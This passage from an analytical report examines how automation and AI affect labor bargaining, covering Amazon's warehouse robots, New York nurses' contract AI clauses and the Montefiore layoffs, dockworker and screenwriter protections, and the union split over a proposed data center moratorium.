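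Amazon may not need layoffs to cut these jobs. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that turnover among the company's hourly workers was about 150 percent a year. At that rate, 500 people would leave a site of 4,000 every month, and Amazon could cut 1,200 jobs in less than three months by not replacing workers who left. It is harder for a union to rally workers against unfilled vacancies than against layoffs.

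Amazon's own totals are consistent with robots letting it avoid hiring. It had about 1.6 million employees at the end of 2021 and slightly fewer at the end of 2025, while its annual sales grew by about half. Robots explain only some of this difference, because Amazon also hired too many people during the pandemic, prices rose, and its cloud business, which has few warehouse workers, grew quickly.

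Amazon's clearest job cuts have been in its offices. It announced 14,000 corporate layoffs in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January 2026, together almost 9 percent of its roughly 350,000 corporate employees. In June 2025 Andy Jassy, the chief executive, had told staff that AI would shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. When Amazon announced the October cuts, it described AI as transformative but also said it needed fewer layers of management. Days later Jassy told investors the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now", and blamed a culture with too many layers. AI may still have contributed indirectly, because Amazon was spending heavily on data centers and had reason to save elsewhere, but Jassy also denied that the cuts had a financial motive.

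So far, automation has changed what most warehouse workers do. At a warehouse in Tracy, California, with hundreds of robots, more of the work is now monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting, according to Stenlund's *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (2026). A senior manager there was unsure whether robots would eventually replace the warehouse's jobs, including his own, as the headline of IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026) suggests.

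Working with robots has mixed effects on health. A 2025 study in the journal *ILR Review* found 40 percent fewer severe injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its traditional ones, but 77 percent more minor injuries of the kind caused by repetitive work, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊"机器人员工"数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026). Workers' posts on Reddit were also mixed, describing the robotic sites as less tiring physically but more tiring mentally. Amazon says its overall rate of recorded injuries has fallen 43 percent since 2019, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). That is compatible with the study's findings, because a company-wide fall does not show what robots did at a particular site. A union could bargain over the pace of work even if no one loses a job.

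### Does automation make a strike weaker or stronger?

Sloss told the rally that workers would get nothing unless they were willing to "shut the system down". Automation could make that harder, because managers and temporary workers may be able to keep a building running if machines do most of the lifting and sorting. Simpler tasks also take less time to teach, so strikers are easier to replace. Workers who have watched a nearby site lose 1,200 jobs may also be afraid to give their employer another reason to automate.

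The opposite argument is that each remaining worker can do more damage by striking. Suppose a warehouse the size of Amazon's in Stone Mountain takes in $1 million a day before wages and pays each worker $200 a day. Robots then let 2,800 people handle 10 percent more items. If a strike closes the building, the company loses its income from the warehouse but saves the wages.

| | Before the robots | After the robots |
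|---|---|---|
| Workers on strike | 4,000 | 2,800 |
| Income lost per day | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Wages saved per day | $800,000 | $560,000 |
| Company's net loss per day | $200,000 | $540,000 |
| Strike pay per week, at $500 each | $2 million | $1.4 million |
| Company's loss per dollar of strike pay | $0.70 | $2.70 |

The strike now costs the company almost three times as much and costs the union 30 percent less. A smaller workforce is also easier to organize, because a majority of 2,800 workers takes 1,401 cards instead of the 2,001 needed for 4,000 workers.

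All of this depends on the strike stopping the orders. If Amazon can send nine tenths of them through other warehouses at the same cost, its daily loss after the robots falls from $540,000 to $54,000. That is far less than it would have lost before the robots from a strike that closed the building completely. Strikers at a single site in an automated network with spare capacity could therefore have less leverage than before, even though each of them handles more goods.

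There is little evidence from real warehouses, but most of it suggests that Amazon can work around a strike. The Teamsters struck several Amazon sites, including JFK8, in the days before Christmas 2024, and Amazon said deliveries were unaffected. The company had an interest in saying so, but the strike did not get it to negotiate. The German union Verdi has been calling strikes at Amazon since 2013 and still had no collective agreement after a decade. Even without robots, Amazon could serve German customers from warehouses in Poland.

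Other setbacks had little to do with machines either. In Palmdale and Skokie, Amazon replaced one contractor with others. In British Columbia, the labor board found that Amazon had gone on an unnecessary hiring spree to stop the union from being certified. Robots do not seem to determine election results, since JFK8, Bessemer and Garner all had them and only JFK8's workers voted to unionize.

For now, Amazon's ability to move work between buildings and contractors weakens its workers the most. Automation could add to that ability by making spare capacity cheaper to run, but it has not yet removed the need for people. In the Vulcan test, the robot did not pick the item in more than a quarter of requests, so a walkout by the remaining pickers would have left many orders incomplete. Amazon could train replacements for them fairly quickly, but the technicians who repair the robots would be harder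 to replace. No strike by technicians at an Amazon warehouse has yet tested how much that matters.

The drivers whom the Teamsters claim to have organized in Merrillville might have similar leverage. A few drivers move the trucks for the entire site, and if they all stopped work, the robots inside could soon run out of goods to move. They also work directly for Amazon, so the company cannot get rid of them by dropping a contractor. But Amazon could hire other drivers or send the trucks to another warehouse, so the union would probably need to organize drivers at several neighboring sites before a strike could do much harm. It claims to have organized drivers at two other warehouses, but those are in Kentucky and Missouri.

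## The New York nurses' strike and other contracts that limit AI

Amazon's American warehouse workers have no contract through which to bargain over robots, but unions of nurses, screenwriters and dockworkers have used their contracts since 2023 to limit AI or automation. The limits vary widely in strength, and the nurses were testing theirs within months of winning them.

### Forty-one days on strike

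Almost 15,000 members of the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) walked out on 12 January 2026 at the Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian hospital systems. It was the city's largest nurses' strike, according to Fierce Healthcare's *NYC's largest nurse strike ends after 41 days with NewYork-Presbyterian deal*. Sanders and Mamdani joined the striking nurses. The nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai returned to work in mid-February, while about 4,000 at NewYork-Presbyterian stayed on strike until management offered a second deal, which Fortune (2026) reported on 20 February.

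The nurses won raises of about 12 percent over three years and kept health insurance without premiums, according to Gothamist. In 2023 they won a larger raise after striking for only three days. This time the hospitals hired thousands of temporary staff and stayed largely open, though some patients had to wait for appointments or surgery. Paying 15,000 nurses $500 a week would have used up $10 million in about nine days.

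NYSNA says the settlements gave more than 20,000 nurses at 12 private hospitals their first contract terms on AI. That total includes hospitals that settled without a strike.

### What the hospitals agreed to

Gothamist read the agreements at Mount Sinai Hospital, Montefiore and NewYork-Presbyterian. All three let nurses use their clinical judgment to override an AI recommendation, and raise concerns about technology without punishment. If AI shrinks the workforce, management must meet with the union to discuss the effects.

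*Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI* (Hughes, 2026) quotes Montefiore's version of the AI clause, which applies if AI "causes a diminishment" in staffing or undermines nurses' ability to care for patients. The hospital is then supposed to meet with the union to "avoid those impacts".

The hospitals gave up the power to punish nurses for overruling AI tools, but under the published wording they kept the right to choose and introduce those tools and, after a meeting, to cut jobs. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), a trade publication, described the terms as "protections to prevent nurses from losing their jobs to AI", which overstates them. *From the Picket Line to the Bottom Line*, a commentary in a University of Miami law review, describes nurses as moving beyond pay "into the realm of operational control". The nurses' right to overrule AI tools fits that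 description, but the hospitals still control staffing decisions.

### The first test, at Montefiore

Soon after the strike, 12 Montefiore nurses found that their workflow had changed without explanation. They worked in utilization review, reading patients' charts and justifying to insurers the care doctors had ordered. A union representative told them on 6 May that the hospital planned to eliminate their positions, according to The Real News Network. On 28 May the hospital sent them letters giving 45 days' notice, according to the Bronx Times article *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*. The work was to go to Datavant, a health-data company.

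In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), a union official called the layoffs a violation of the new contract. Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and described the new system as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. According to Ajita Mathew, a Montefiore nurse, management said Datavant was not AI.

The union has since filed a grievance, a formal complaint alleging that Montefiore broke the contract by never meeting with the union about the change. Hughes reported in December that the hospital's executives say they do not know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the AI clause may not apply.

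That is a poor excuse, since Montefiore chose the company and could ask. But it reveals a weakness in the clause, because the union has to show that the technology is AI and that it caused the loss of staff. If Datavant's employees do much of the work, the hospital can call the change ordinary outsourcing, although the 12 nurses lose their jobs either way. A clause covering any new technology or outside contractor would have avoided this argument.

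Even if the union wins, the nurses may not get their jobs back. An arbitrator could order Montefiore to hold the meeting, or perhaps to reinstate the nurses until it does. Either order would come months after the jobs were due to end on 12 July. The World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026) says the contract has "no meaningful protections against AI-led job losses". The site is hostile to the union's leaders, but the record so far supports its claim about job losses.

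### Notice and consultation

A duty to meet can still be useful if the meeting comes early enough. Workers then have the time and information to propose something the employer had not considered. Marilyn Shuler, who lost her position after 39 years at Montefiore, wanted the hospital to keep a licensed nurse on the final review and use AI to support the staff. That could have saved some of the 12 jobs while letting software prepare the files. But the employer can still go ahead with its original plan after consulting workers.

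Some clauses give workers even less protection. A June 2026 memorandum published by Harvard (2026) leaves the use of AI to the university's "sole discretion". The union can raise concerns in a committee, and the university will bargain over AI's effects on working conditions "to the extent required" by federal labor law. The union also withdrew its proposal on AI.

Harvard would have had to follow federal law anyway, so the union gained little beyond a place to complain. It may even have signed away a right, since the law sometimes requires an employer to bargain over a decision itself as well as its effects.

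### Keeping a person in charge

The right to override AI addresses a problem that some nurses already report. In a 2024 survey of 2,300 members of National Nurses United, NYSNA's parent union, 29 percent said they could not override AI with their own judgment, according to Healthcare Brew. The union surveyed its own members during a campaign on the subject, so the figure may not hold for all nurses.

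Scientific American describes a case in which an AI alert led to an urgent order for a patient whose weak kidneys were a reason not to follow it. A nurse objected, and colleagues treated the objection as defiance. Under the New York contracts, that nurse could refuse the AI's recommendation and have the union's backing in any dispute over discipline.

The clause lets nurses correct the AI but doesn't give them time to do it, and without extra staff, correcting it can become a constant duty. A cancer nurse in Sacramento told the Associated Press, in a story republished by the Manila Bulletin, that false alarms were so frequent that it was hard to tell which alerts were accurate. Nurses at Mount Sinai also have to check the work of an AI assistant called Sofiya, as Maher reported before the strike.

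Clinical judgment also does not obviously extend to scheduling decisions. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for someone who can override the scheduling system. A nurse in that position would need a separate contract clause on scheduling.

The Writers Guild of America protects the human role through pay and credit. Its members struck for 148 days in 2023, and under the contract that followed, studios cannot treat AI as a writer or force writers to use it. Studios must also tell writers when material they give them came from AI. A studio that hires someone to fix a screenplay drafted by a chatbot must pay the fee for a first screenplay, not the lower fee for a rewrite.

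This removes one way of saving money with AI, but a studio can still make fewer shows or hire fewer writers. The Writers Guild of America says in its summary of its 2026 contract that a shrinking industry has reduced the number of jobs. The guild does not blame AI for that, and the contract's AI terms could not have prevented it.

### Limits on replacing staff

Dockworkers have the strictest limits. In October 2024, members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) struck for three days and stopped container traffic at 14 ports on the East and Gulf Coasts. They returned to work after employers agreed to a 62 percent raise over six years, and the two sides settled the dispute over automation in January 2025. Nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the contract, which covers 24,000 container workers until September 2030, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly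 approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*.

Employers may not install equipment "devoid of human interaction", according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. For other new technology, the union's vice president described a procedure, which FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* sets out:

1. The employer and the union discuss the technology in detail at the port concerned.
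2. The employer demonstrates it for 30 days.
3. Both sides must consent, or an arbitrator makes a binding decision.
4. The employer may not reduce staffing or hours because of the technology.

An employer has to repeat the process for each terminal, even within one port. The contract also bars automation, AI and quantum computing from clerical work. Because this rule names both the work and several kinds of technology, an employer would struggle to avoid it by arguing, as Montefiore does, that its software may not be AI.

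The terms protect current workers better than future ones. At a semi-automated terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, one person watching a video feed can operate several cranes, while a traditional terminal assigns at least one operator to each. The union won a minimum of one worker per crane, but Labor Notes points out that this is still less labor than the cranes would need without semi-automation.

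The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 such cranes. If a traditional crane needed two operators per shift, 36 of them would employ 72 people, while the contract requires at least 36. No current dockworker would lose a job, but the port would hire 36 fewer people per shift. Amazon's robotics team planned for the same kind of avoided hiring.

Harold Daggett, the ILA's president, nevertheless claimed "full protections against automation", according to The Maritime Executive. Both sides had compromised, with employers dropping their automation demands in exchange for the new language on technology, Lloyd's List (2025) reported.

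The dockworkers' greater leverage is probably the main reason they got a say over new technology while the nurses got only a meeting. The dockworkers' three-day strike closed the ports to containers, but temporary nurses kept the hospitals running during the nurses' six-week strike. Donald Trump, then president-elect, also backed the dockworkers against automation. Their union, the ILA, could concentrate on automation because it had already settled pay, whereas the nurses were also defending their health benefits and staffing rules.

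### Pay and retraining

Another approach is to allow the machines and give workers part of the gain. Since 1960, when shipping containers began to eliminate much of their work, dockworkers have received "container royalties" linked to the tonnage they handle. Employers later set a tonnage cap and kept half of the royalties above it. The new contract restores the full royalties, which could be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to each worker at the busiest ports.

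Royalties give workers a share of the gain from technology that moves more cargo, and so a reason to accept it. Sanders wants to share such gains in a similar way, through shorter hours. But people the port never hires get no royalties. The union's interests also differ slightly from its members', because it takes 10 percent of royalties in dues and only 0.9 percent of ordinary pay.

Retraining helps workers only if it leads to a job. The dock contract, published by USMX (2025), the port employers' alliance, requires employers to provide "all necessary training" on new equipment. In Bayonne the added jobs are in crane maintenance, so training gives operators a way to stay. In its letter to the 12 nurses, Montefiore promised only to help look for suitable positions during the 45 days.

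### Control over data and likeness

Writers also want a say over whether AI companies can train on their scripts. The 2023 contract preserved the guild's ability to challenge such training, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023), but did not ban it.

The 2026 contract, which runs until 1 May 2030, keeps the earlier AI terms and requires companies to tell the guild in writing when they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can ask to discuss the license, including payment for writers, but the company does not have to agree to pay. The company has nothing to report if an AI developer trains on scripts without a license.

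The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* described the contract summary as "fairly light" on AI. The guild's health fund was a more urgent problem, and the guild secured at least $321 million in additional contributions for it. AI got less weight in a contract that lasts four years, which is a long time given how fast the technology is changing.

Actors have firmer control over their likeness. Their 2023 contract requires studios to get a performer's consent and pay for using a digital replica, so a studio cannot scan an extra and keep reusing the scan without asking. The consent rule offers less protection against invented characters who resemble no particular person.

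Nurses' work can become training data too. NYSNA has warned that virtual nursing "teaches a machine to do what only a real nurse can". The AI terms reported from the New York contracts give nurses no control over whether their work is used to train AI.

### What happens when an employer breaks the rules

Unions enforce these terms mainly through arbitration. The union files a grievance, and if the two sides cannot settle it, an arbitrator chosen by both sides decides. Courts rarely overturn the decision. Arbitration spares unionized workers the long wait for the NLRB, but what they can win depends on the contract.

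New York's nurses already have a staffing rule that arbitrators can enforce with monetary awards. An arbitrator awarded more than $270,000 to nurses in an understaffed intensive care unit at NewYork-Presbyterian. The hospital asked a federal court to throw out the award, arguing that it had tried in good faith to hire and that the sum was "punitive", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *NewYork-Presbyterian pushes back on 2 legal wins for union*. The court upheld the award, according to the headline of Human Resources Director's *Court affirms $275,000 nurse understaffing award against New York-Presbyterian* (2026).

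Such staffing rules may protect bedside nurses' jobs from AI better than the AI clauses do. If a unit must have eight nurses, the hospital cannot replace one of them with software. The 12 Montefiore nurses handled insurance cases, so rules based on the number of patients in a unit probably did not help them.

The dock contract also allows a penalty of $10,000 a day, paid into the royalty fund, against an employer that breaks it. At the top wage of $63 an hour, which dockworkers reach at the end of the contract, an eight-hour shift costs $504, so the penalty equals the wages for about 20 shifts. An employer that broke the rules to save five shifts a day would lose money, but one that saved 50 would still save money after paying the penalty, unless the arbitrator also ordered it to stop. No report of an employer paying the penalty has turned up.

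The published wording at Montefiore includes no penalty. If each of the 12 nurses cost the hospital $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, eliminating their jobs would save $1.8 million a year, minus Datavant's fee. A penalty like the dockworkers' would cost $3.65 million a year, more than the layoffs would save. Montefiore apparently didn't hold a meeting, though one would have cost almost nothing. This may be more because it had little fear of the clause than because it gained anything by avoiding the conversation.

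### How many workers the clauses cover

The nurses' and dockworkers' contracts cover about 44,000 people, and the guild's covers roughly 11,500 writers. Together that is about 56,000 people, or 0.04 percent of American wage and salary workers. The full share of workers covered by AI terms is higher, because other unions have them too. But even if every union contract had them, they would cover only the 11 percent of workers whom unions represent, few of whom work in finance or professional services.

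Unions can answer that one contract makes the next easier to win. Nurses at Mission Hospital in North Carolina added AI terms in 2024, and nurses at Allegheny General Hospital followed this autumn, as reported in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). This is progress, but so far it has mostly reached workers who already have a union.

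### Whether the limits cost too much

Port employers argue that American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore (Fortune, 2025). If they are right, importers and their customers pay for the delay. Requiring a new process at every terminal could also hold back equipment that has already worked safely at a neighboring one. But the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Automated ports may still be cheaper to run, so employers have good reason to want them and dockworkers have good reason to resist.

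Delaying a useful tool in hospitals could harm patients. Michelle Collins, dean of Loyola University's nursing college, told the Associated Press that it would be "foolish to turn our back on this completely". The New York terms do not require that, since hospitals can introduce a tool without the union's consent. If Datavant handled routine insurance files as well as nurses did, Montefiore could spend the savings on patient care.

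Shuler replied that most of the cases were complex and "don't fit a template", and told The Guardian that the nurses were "not against technology", according to TechSpot. Montefiore could settle much of this with a trial, running the new system alongside the nurses for a few months and comparing how often insurers refused to pay. Neither side has published such figures. The dockworkers' 30-day demonstration is a better model for this dispute than a meeting after the layoffs.

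### Competitors without a union

A contract does not bind nonunion rivals, which can automate, cut their prices and take the customers that the protected jobs depend on. This objection is strongest where customers can easily go elsewhere.

The ILA's contract reduces the problem by covering ports from Maine to Texas, so shipping lines cannot avoid its terms by moving from Savannah to Houston. They can use West Coast ports, where a different union's contract allows fully autonomous cranes, but hauling cargo overland to eastern cities costs more. The writers' contract covers the major studios, but not AI companies or independent creators who make videos without writers. A Bronx hospital keeps most of its patients because they live nearby, but it can have its paperwork done anywhere.

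Nurses face the same risk from telehealth. NYSNA says big telehealth companies are hiring lower-paid nurses from nonunion states to treat patients by video. A hospital's contract could restrict its use of these companies, but it could not set their staffing or stop a nonunion hospital from using them. National Nurses United is therefore seeking legislation as well as contract terms, according to LaborPress' *Twelve Laid Off NYSNA-Represented Nurses At Montefiore Hospital In The Bronx*.

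## The Capitol press conference and the union split over pausing data centers

The nurses' union took its demand for legislation to Washington on 16 April 2026, four days after the Union Now rally, while the 12 Montefiore nurses were still in their jobs. Its co-president Jamie Brown joined Sanders at a press conference on Capitol Hill. According to the AFT, the other speakers were Sara Nelson, Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers, Randi Weingarten of the AFT and Becky Pringle of the National Education Association, the larger of the two national teachers' unions.

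Sanders made the most dramatic forecast. He said that without substantial regulation, "in 10 years, the idea of a manufacturing job ...", and he said the same of warehouse workers. The Detroit Free Press reported both predictions, and Development Docket's *Sanders and UAW's Fain Call for AI Moratorium* (2026) reproduces them. TechRadar's *‘Go to hell’* includes only the one about manufacturing and omits the condition, which makes the warning sound like an unconditional forecast. Even with the condition, the prediction is extreme, since the long-term goal of Amazon's robotics team is well short of full automation.

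According to the Senate HELP Committee, Sanders's staff got their earlier figure of nearly 100 million jobs by asking ChatGPT to identify the tasks in federal job descriptions that machines could perform. The figure is closer to an estimate of jobs exposed to AI than to a forecast of job losses.

Fain compared AI with NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. He said its supporters had promised new jobs, and retraining for anyone who lost one, but "instead of all that, we got millions of jobs and thousands of communities destroyed", the Miami Herald reported. "Millions" is too high for NAFTA alone, since even the Economic Policy Institute, a critic of the agreement, put the loss at about 700,000 jobs by 2010. But Fain's main point was that the people who lose their jobs may get none of the gains, as happened in many factory towns. On the same day, Stellantis, whose American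 autoworkers belong to Fain's union, announced a five-year AI partnership with Microsoft.

Shapero reported in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* that Shuler called the race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous". She urged workers to seek protection in union contracts and urged Congress to pass laws. Weingarten doubted that contracts were enough and questioned "doing this contract by contract" when the problem was national. Nelson went further than either and said "we're not going to take one step forward until regulation is in place."

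### What the moratorium bill would halt

Sanders opened the event by calling for a moratorium on data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a moratorium bill on 25 March. The bill would slow AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

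The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would cover any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. It would also cover sites with a capacity above 20 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 16,000 homes, if they have the high-powered server racks or liquid cooling that AI chips usually need. Construction and upgrades could not "commence or proceed", so crews would have to stop work on half-built sites. Existing data centers could keep running, but their owners might not be able to install faster chips.

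The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and ensured that:

- federal officials review and approve AI products before their release;
- workers benefit from AI and robotics, including through policies to prevent displacement, and the public shares in the companies' wealth;
- new data centers do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies;
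- affected communities can reject a data center;
- data centers create union jobs, with prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which set terms for all the trades on a site before work begins.

The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI to countries without comparable laws. Probably no country has all of these laws, so on a strict reading the ban would apply to exports to every country.

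The bill includes a finding that Amazon plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. Like the headlines, this wrongly presents workers Amazon would avoid hiring as workers it would dismiss.

### From fewer data centers to protected jobs

The bill can protect workers only if several things happen in turn:

1. Halting construction limits the computing power available for AI.
2. With less computing power, AI improves and spreads more slowly.
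3. Employers therefore replace fewer workers in the meantime.
4. Congress uses the time to pass protections that work.

The moratorium would limit computing power in the United States, though the country already has more than 4,000 data centers. Some construction would move abroad. The export ban would make that harder, but Chinese companies make their own AI chips. The bill also would not stop American employers from renting AI that runs on servers overseas.

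Limited computing power would slow AI without stopping it, because better software gets more work out of the same machines. Suppose today's data centers could do the work of 100,000 people, and each year programmers halve the computing power that a task needs. After three years, the same data centers could do the work of 800,000 people. If companies had also doubled their computing power every year, the total would be 6.4 million. In this hypothetical example, the moratorium would prevent most of the growth, but AI could still do eight times as much work.

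It is less clear that employers would replace fewer workers. They can still install existing software, as Montefiore may have done. A shortage of computing power would protect some jobs by making AI more expensive. But a company that expects to save a $30-an-hour wage can outbid a student who wants help with homework, so the shortage might reduce harmless uses before it reduces those that eliminate jobs.

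The moratorium's main effect would be to change the bargaining in Congress. Construction now continues if Congress does nothing, which suits AI companies. Under the moratorium, it would stay frozen until Congress acted, which would give the companies a reason to accept worker protections in exchange for lifting the freeze. As long as most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, 41 senators could hold out for better terms.

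But a Congress with enough votes to halt construction might well have enough to pass the protections directly. A halt could still be easier to agree on, because lawmakers who all want to help workers may disagree about how. The bill's greater weakness is that it doesn't say what would count as preventing displacement. No law can ensure that AI never displaces a worker, so a strict reading would make the moratorium permanent. In practice, Congress would decide whether it had met the conditions, and a later majority could lift the moratorium after doing very little to protect workers.

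### Which unions want a pause

In June, Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) found that only two of the union leaders who had stood with Sanders, Brown and Nelson, explicitly supported a slowdown. The nurses' union had endorsed the bill. The flight attendants' union had not, although Nelson said "we got to slow down and have some regulation in place".

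In a fact sheet, National Nurses United (2026) objects to hospitals using software from Palantir, a data-analysis company, to automate staffing, scheduling and bed allocation. The union says the aim is to cut staff, and cites hospital executives as saying that Palantir manages 21 percent of American hospital beds. These are good reasons to want rules on AI in hospitals, but weaker reasons to stop building data centers, because the software runs on existing computers.

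Weingarten told reporters in May that the AFT did not support a moratorium. "We did not call for the moratorium," she said of the press conference, adding that the union was deferring to the AFL-CIO. But the American Association of University Professors, an AFT affiliate, endorsed the bill. The AAUP complained that university administrators were signing multimillion-dollar contracts with AI companies that admitted they had no defined educational uses for their products.

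By December the national leaders of a third union, the Office and Professional Employees, had called for limits on data centers, according to Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026). Some local unions of teachers, hotel staff and home care workers had joined coalitions against the projects, often because of developers' tax breaks.

### Why construction unions oppose one

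North America's Building Trades Unions, the federation of construction unions, represents more than 3 million workers in the United States and Canada. One of its members, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), has about 900,000 members, more than three times as many as the nurses' and flight attendants' unions combined. In May the IBEW asked its members to lobby Congress to oppose any ban on data center construction and instead support strong labor standards on the projects.

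Data centers account for only 2.3 percent of American construction spending, or about $50 billion a year, but the work is concentrated in a few places. An apprentice in Columbus, Ohio, told Labor Notes that data centers made up 60 percent of her IBEW local's work. If jobs are split the same way, a moratorium would put 60 percent of the local's workers out of work unless other projects hired them. Construction workers depend on a steady supply of new projects, and Todd Vachon of Rutgers University told Bloomberg Law that without construction "they're basically on unemployment".

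The building trades would lose work immediately under the moratorium, while any benefit to flight attendants and nurses would be uncertain and come later. The bill does offer the trades union jobs on data centers built after the moratorium, but that would do little for an electrician whose current site has closed. Sanders could have reduced the trades' losses by letting crews finish sites with project labor agreements, although AI companies would still get some of the new computing power.

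Don Slaiman, an IBEW officer near Washington, argues that if unions refuse data center work, it will go to states where unions are weaker. That is a good argument against a local ban, but it doesn't apply to a national one, which would leave developers no other state to go to.

Some union members are less enthusiastic than their officers. Labor Notes, which often sides with members against union leaders, spoke to people from nine locals that build data centers, a small sample. An electrician on an Amazon site in California described 58-hour weeks with crews "working on top of each other". The Columbus apprentice said the sites had almost no fully qualified electricians to train her. Poor training could hurt a young electrician long after the building boom ends. Both workers used pseudonyms because union officers do not want members to criticize the projects in public.

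The AFL-CIO tried to satisfy both groups at its convention in Minneapolis in June. Delegates passed a resolution demanding that union members build data centers and that technology companies pay for their share of energy and water. They also asked for rules on AI at work, including disclosure when employers use it in hiring. According to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, Chrissy Lynch, president of the federation's Massachusetts branch, was among the leaders who opposed a moratorium. She said that hospitals and universities need data centers and that "we can build data centers responsibly".

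Nelson told Bloomberg Law that the resolution fell short, and that unions had to do more than react to AI or add labor provisions. The criticism is fair in one respect, because using union labor to build a data center does nothing for a nurse or an accountant whom the data center later helps to replace. But the federation has 65 unions, and calling for a moratorium would have meant asking some of the largest to give up work for the sake of the others.

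Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests a way for them to cooperate. Because data centers are so unpopular, AI companies need the construction unions' support, and the unions could demand job protection and a share of profits in return. Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), by the organizer Stephen Lerner, urges unions to side with the opponents outright. Jacobin's plan requires less sacrifice, but a developer that rents out computing power cannot guarantee how its customers will use it. OpenAI could promise more because it makes the software, but the reported terms of its deal with the building trades concern apprenticeships and union hiring.

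### Steering AI, or building faster

Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district is in Silicon Valley, shares Sanders's concern about billionaires but does not want a moratorium. In *‘Slow this thing down’*, a report from a joint event at Stanford University, Gambino wrote that Khanna would "steer" AI and follow a "Singapore model" for data centers, emphasizing renewable energy and saving water.

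Singapore is an odd example to use against a moratorium, because its government stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with strict efficiency standards. This suggests that a pause can lead to better rules when a government already knows what it wants. Efficiency standards would not protect jobs, though, so Khanna's approach would need separate labor laws. It would also give up the leverage over AI companies that a halt would provide.

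Supporters of fast construction mostly cite competition with China. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium would wave a "surrender flag" to China, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction* (Daly, 2026). If American companies paused, China could keep building, and American workers might then lose jobs to foreign AI while the profits and taxes went abroad.

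The bill's findings partly support this objection. They cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as favoring a slower pace, but both men said they would want other countries to slow down too. The bill would stop American construction whether or not China did the same. Its export ban gives other countries a reason to pass similar laws, but that reason is weak for China, which already has limited access to the best American chips. Still, the objection is to a long halt by one country, and it does not justify leaving workers without protection while construction continues.

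### AI companies' money in the unions

*Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs*, by Wilkins in Futurism, reports that the AFT has received $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The money pays for the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training program the union announced in July 2025. It aims to teach 400,000 educators over five years, so the funding comes to less than $60 each. Weingarten said at the launch that the academy would put teachers "in the driver's seat", so that they, not the companies, would decide how to use AI in class.

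Teachers need training, and a union may look after their interests better than a software company would. But the companies gain customers if teachers learn on their products, and a union that relies on their money has a reason to avoid a serious fight with them. There is no good evidence that the money decided the AFT's position on the moratorium. Its position matched the AFL-CIO's, and Weingarten sharply criticized the industry in April.

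The construction unions' deals are more closely connected to the political dispute. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta partners with North America's Building Trades Unions* that Meta announced a training partnership with the building trades in August, as the public was turning against data centers. OpenAI and the investment company BlackRock also made deals with these unions. Union officers encourage members to attend county hearings in their work clothes, according to Labor Notes.

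In September OpenAI, SoftBank and the investment company Blackstone joined five construction unions, including the IBEW, to form the American Infrastructure Alliance. It has a multimillion-dollar budget and aims to prevent moratoriums in seven states, beginning with state policy in 2027, according to Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*. In the alliance's own Ohio poll, 67 percent viewed data centers unfavorably and 18 percent favorably. Opinion reversed when the questions included promises of low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. Because the alliance has a stake in the result, the poll is weak evidence that voters would believe those promises from an actual developer.

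### Other laws that unions and Sanders want

Fain supports a 32-hour week, and Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* notes that some AI advocates also expect shorter hours. Unlike a moratorium, a shorter week would let companies use AI, but it would not stop an employer from closing a whole department.

Sanders has also proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers. In the factory described earlier, laying off one worker saves $1,000 a week. If the robot costs $800 a week, a weekly tax of $300 would leave the owner $100 worse off for replacing the worker, and would probably save the job. If the robot costs $400, the owner would still gain $300 a week after the tax, and the government would have $300 a week to help the worker. Both results are useful, but the tax raises no money from a job it saves. Officials would also have to decide which machines and software replaced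 workers, and Montefiore and its nurses disagree about this even for 12 jobs.

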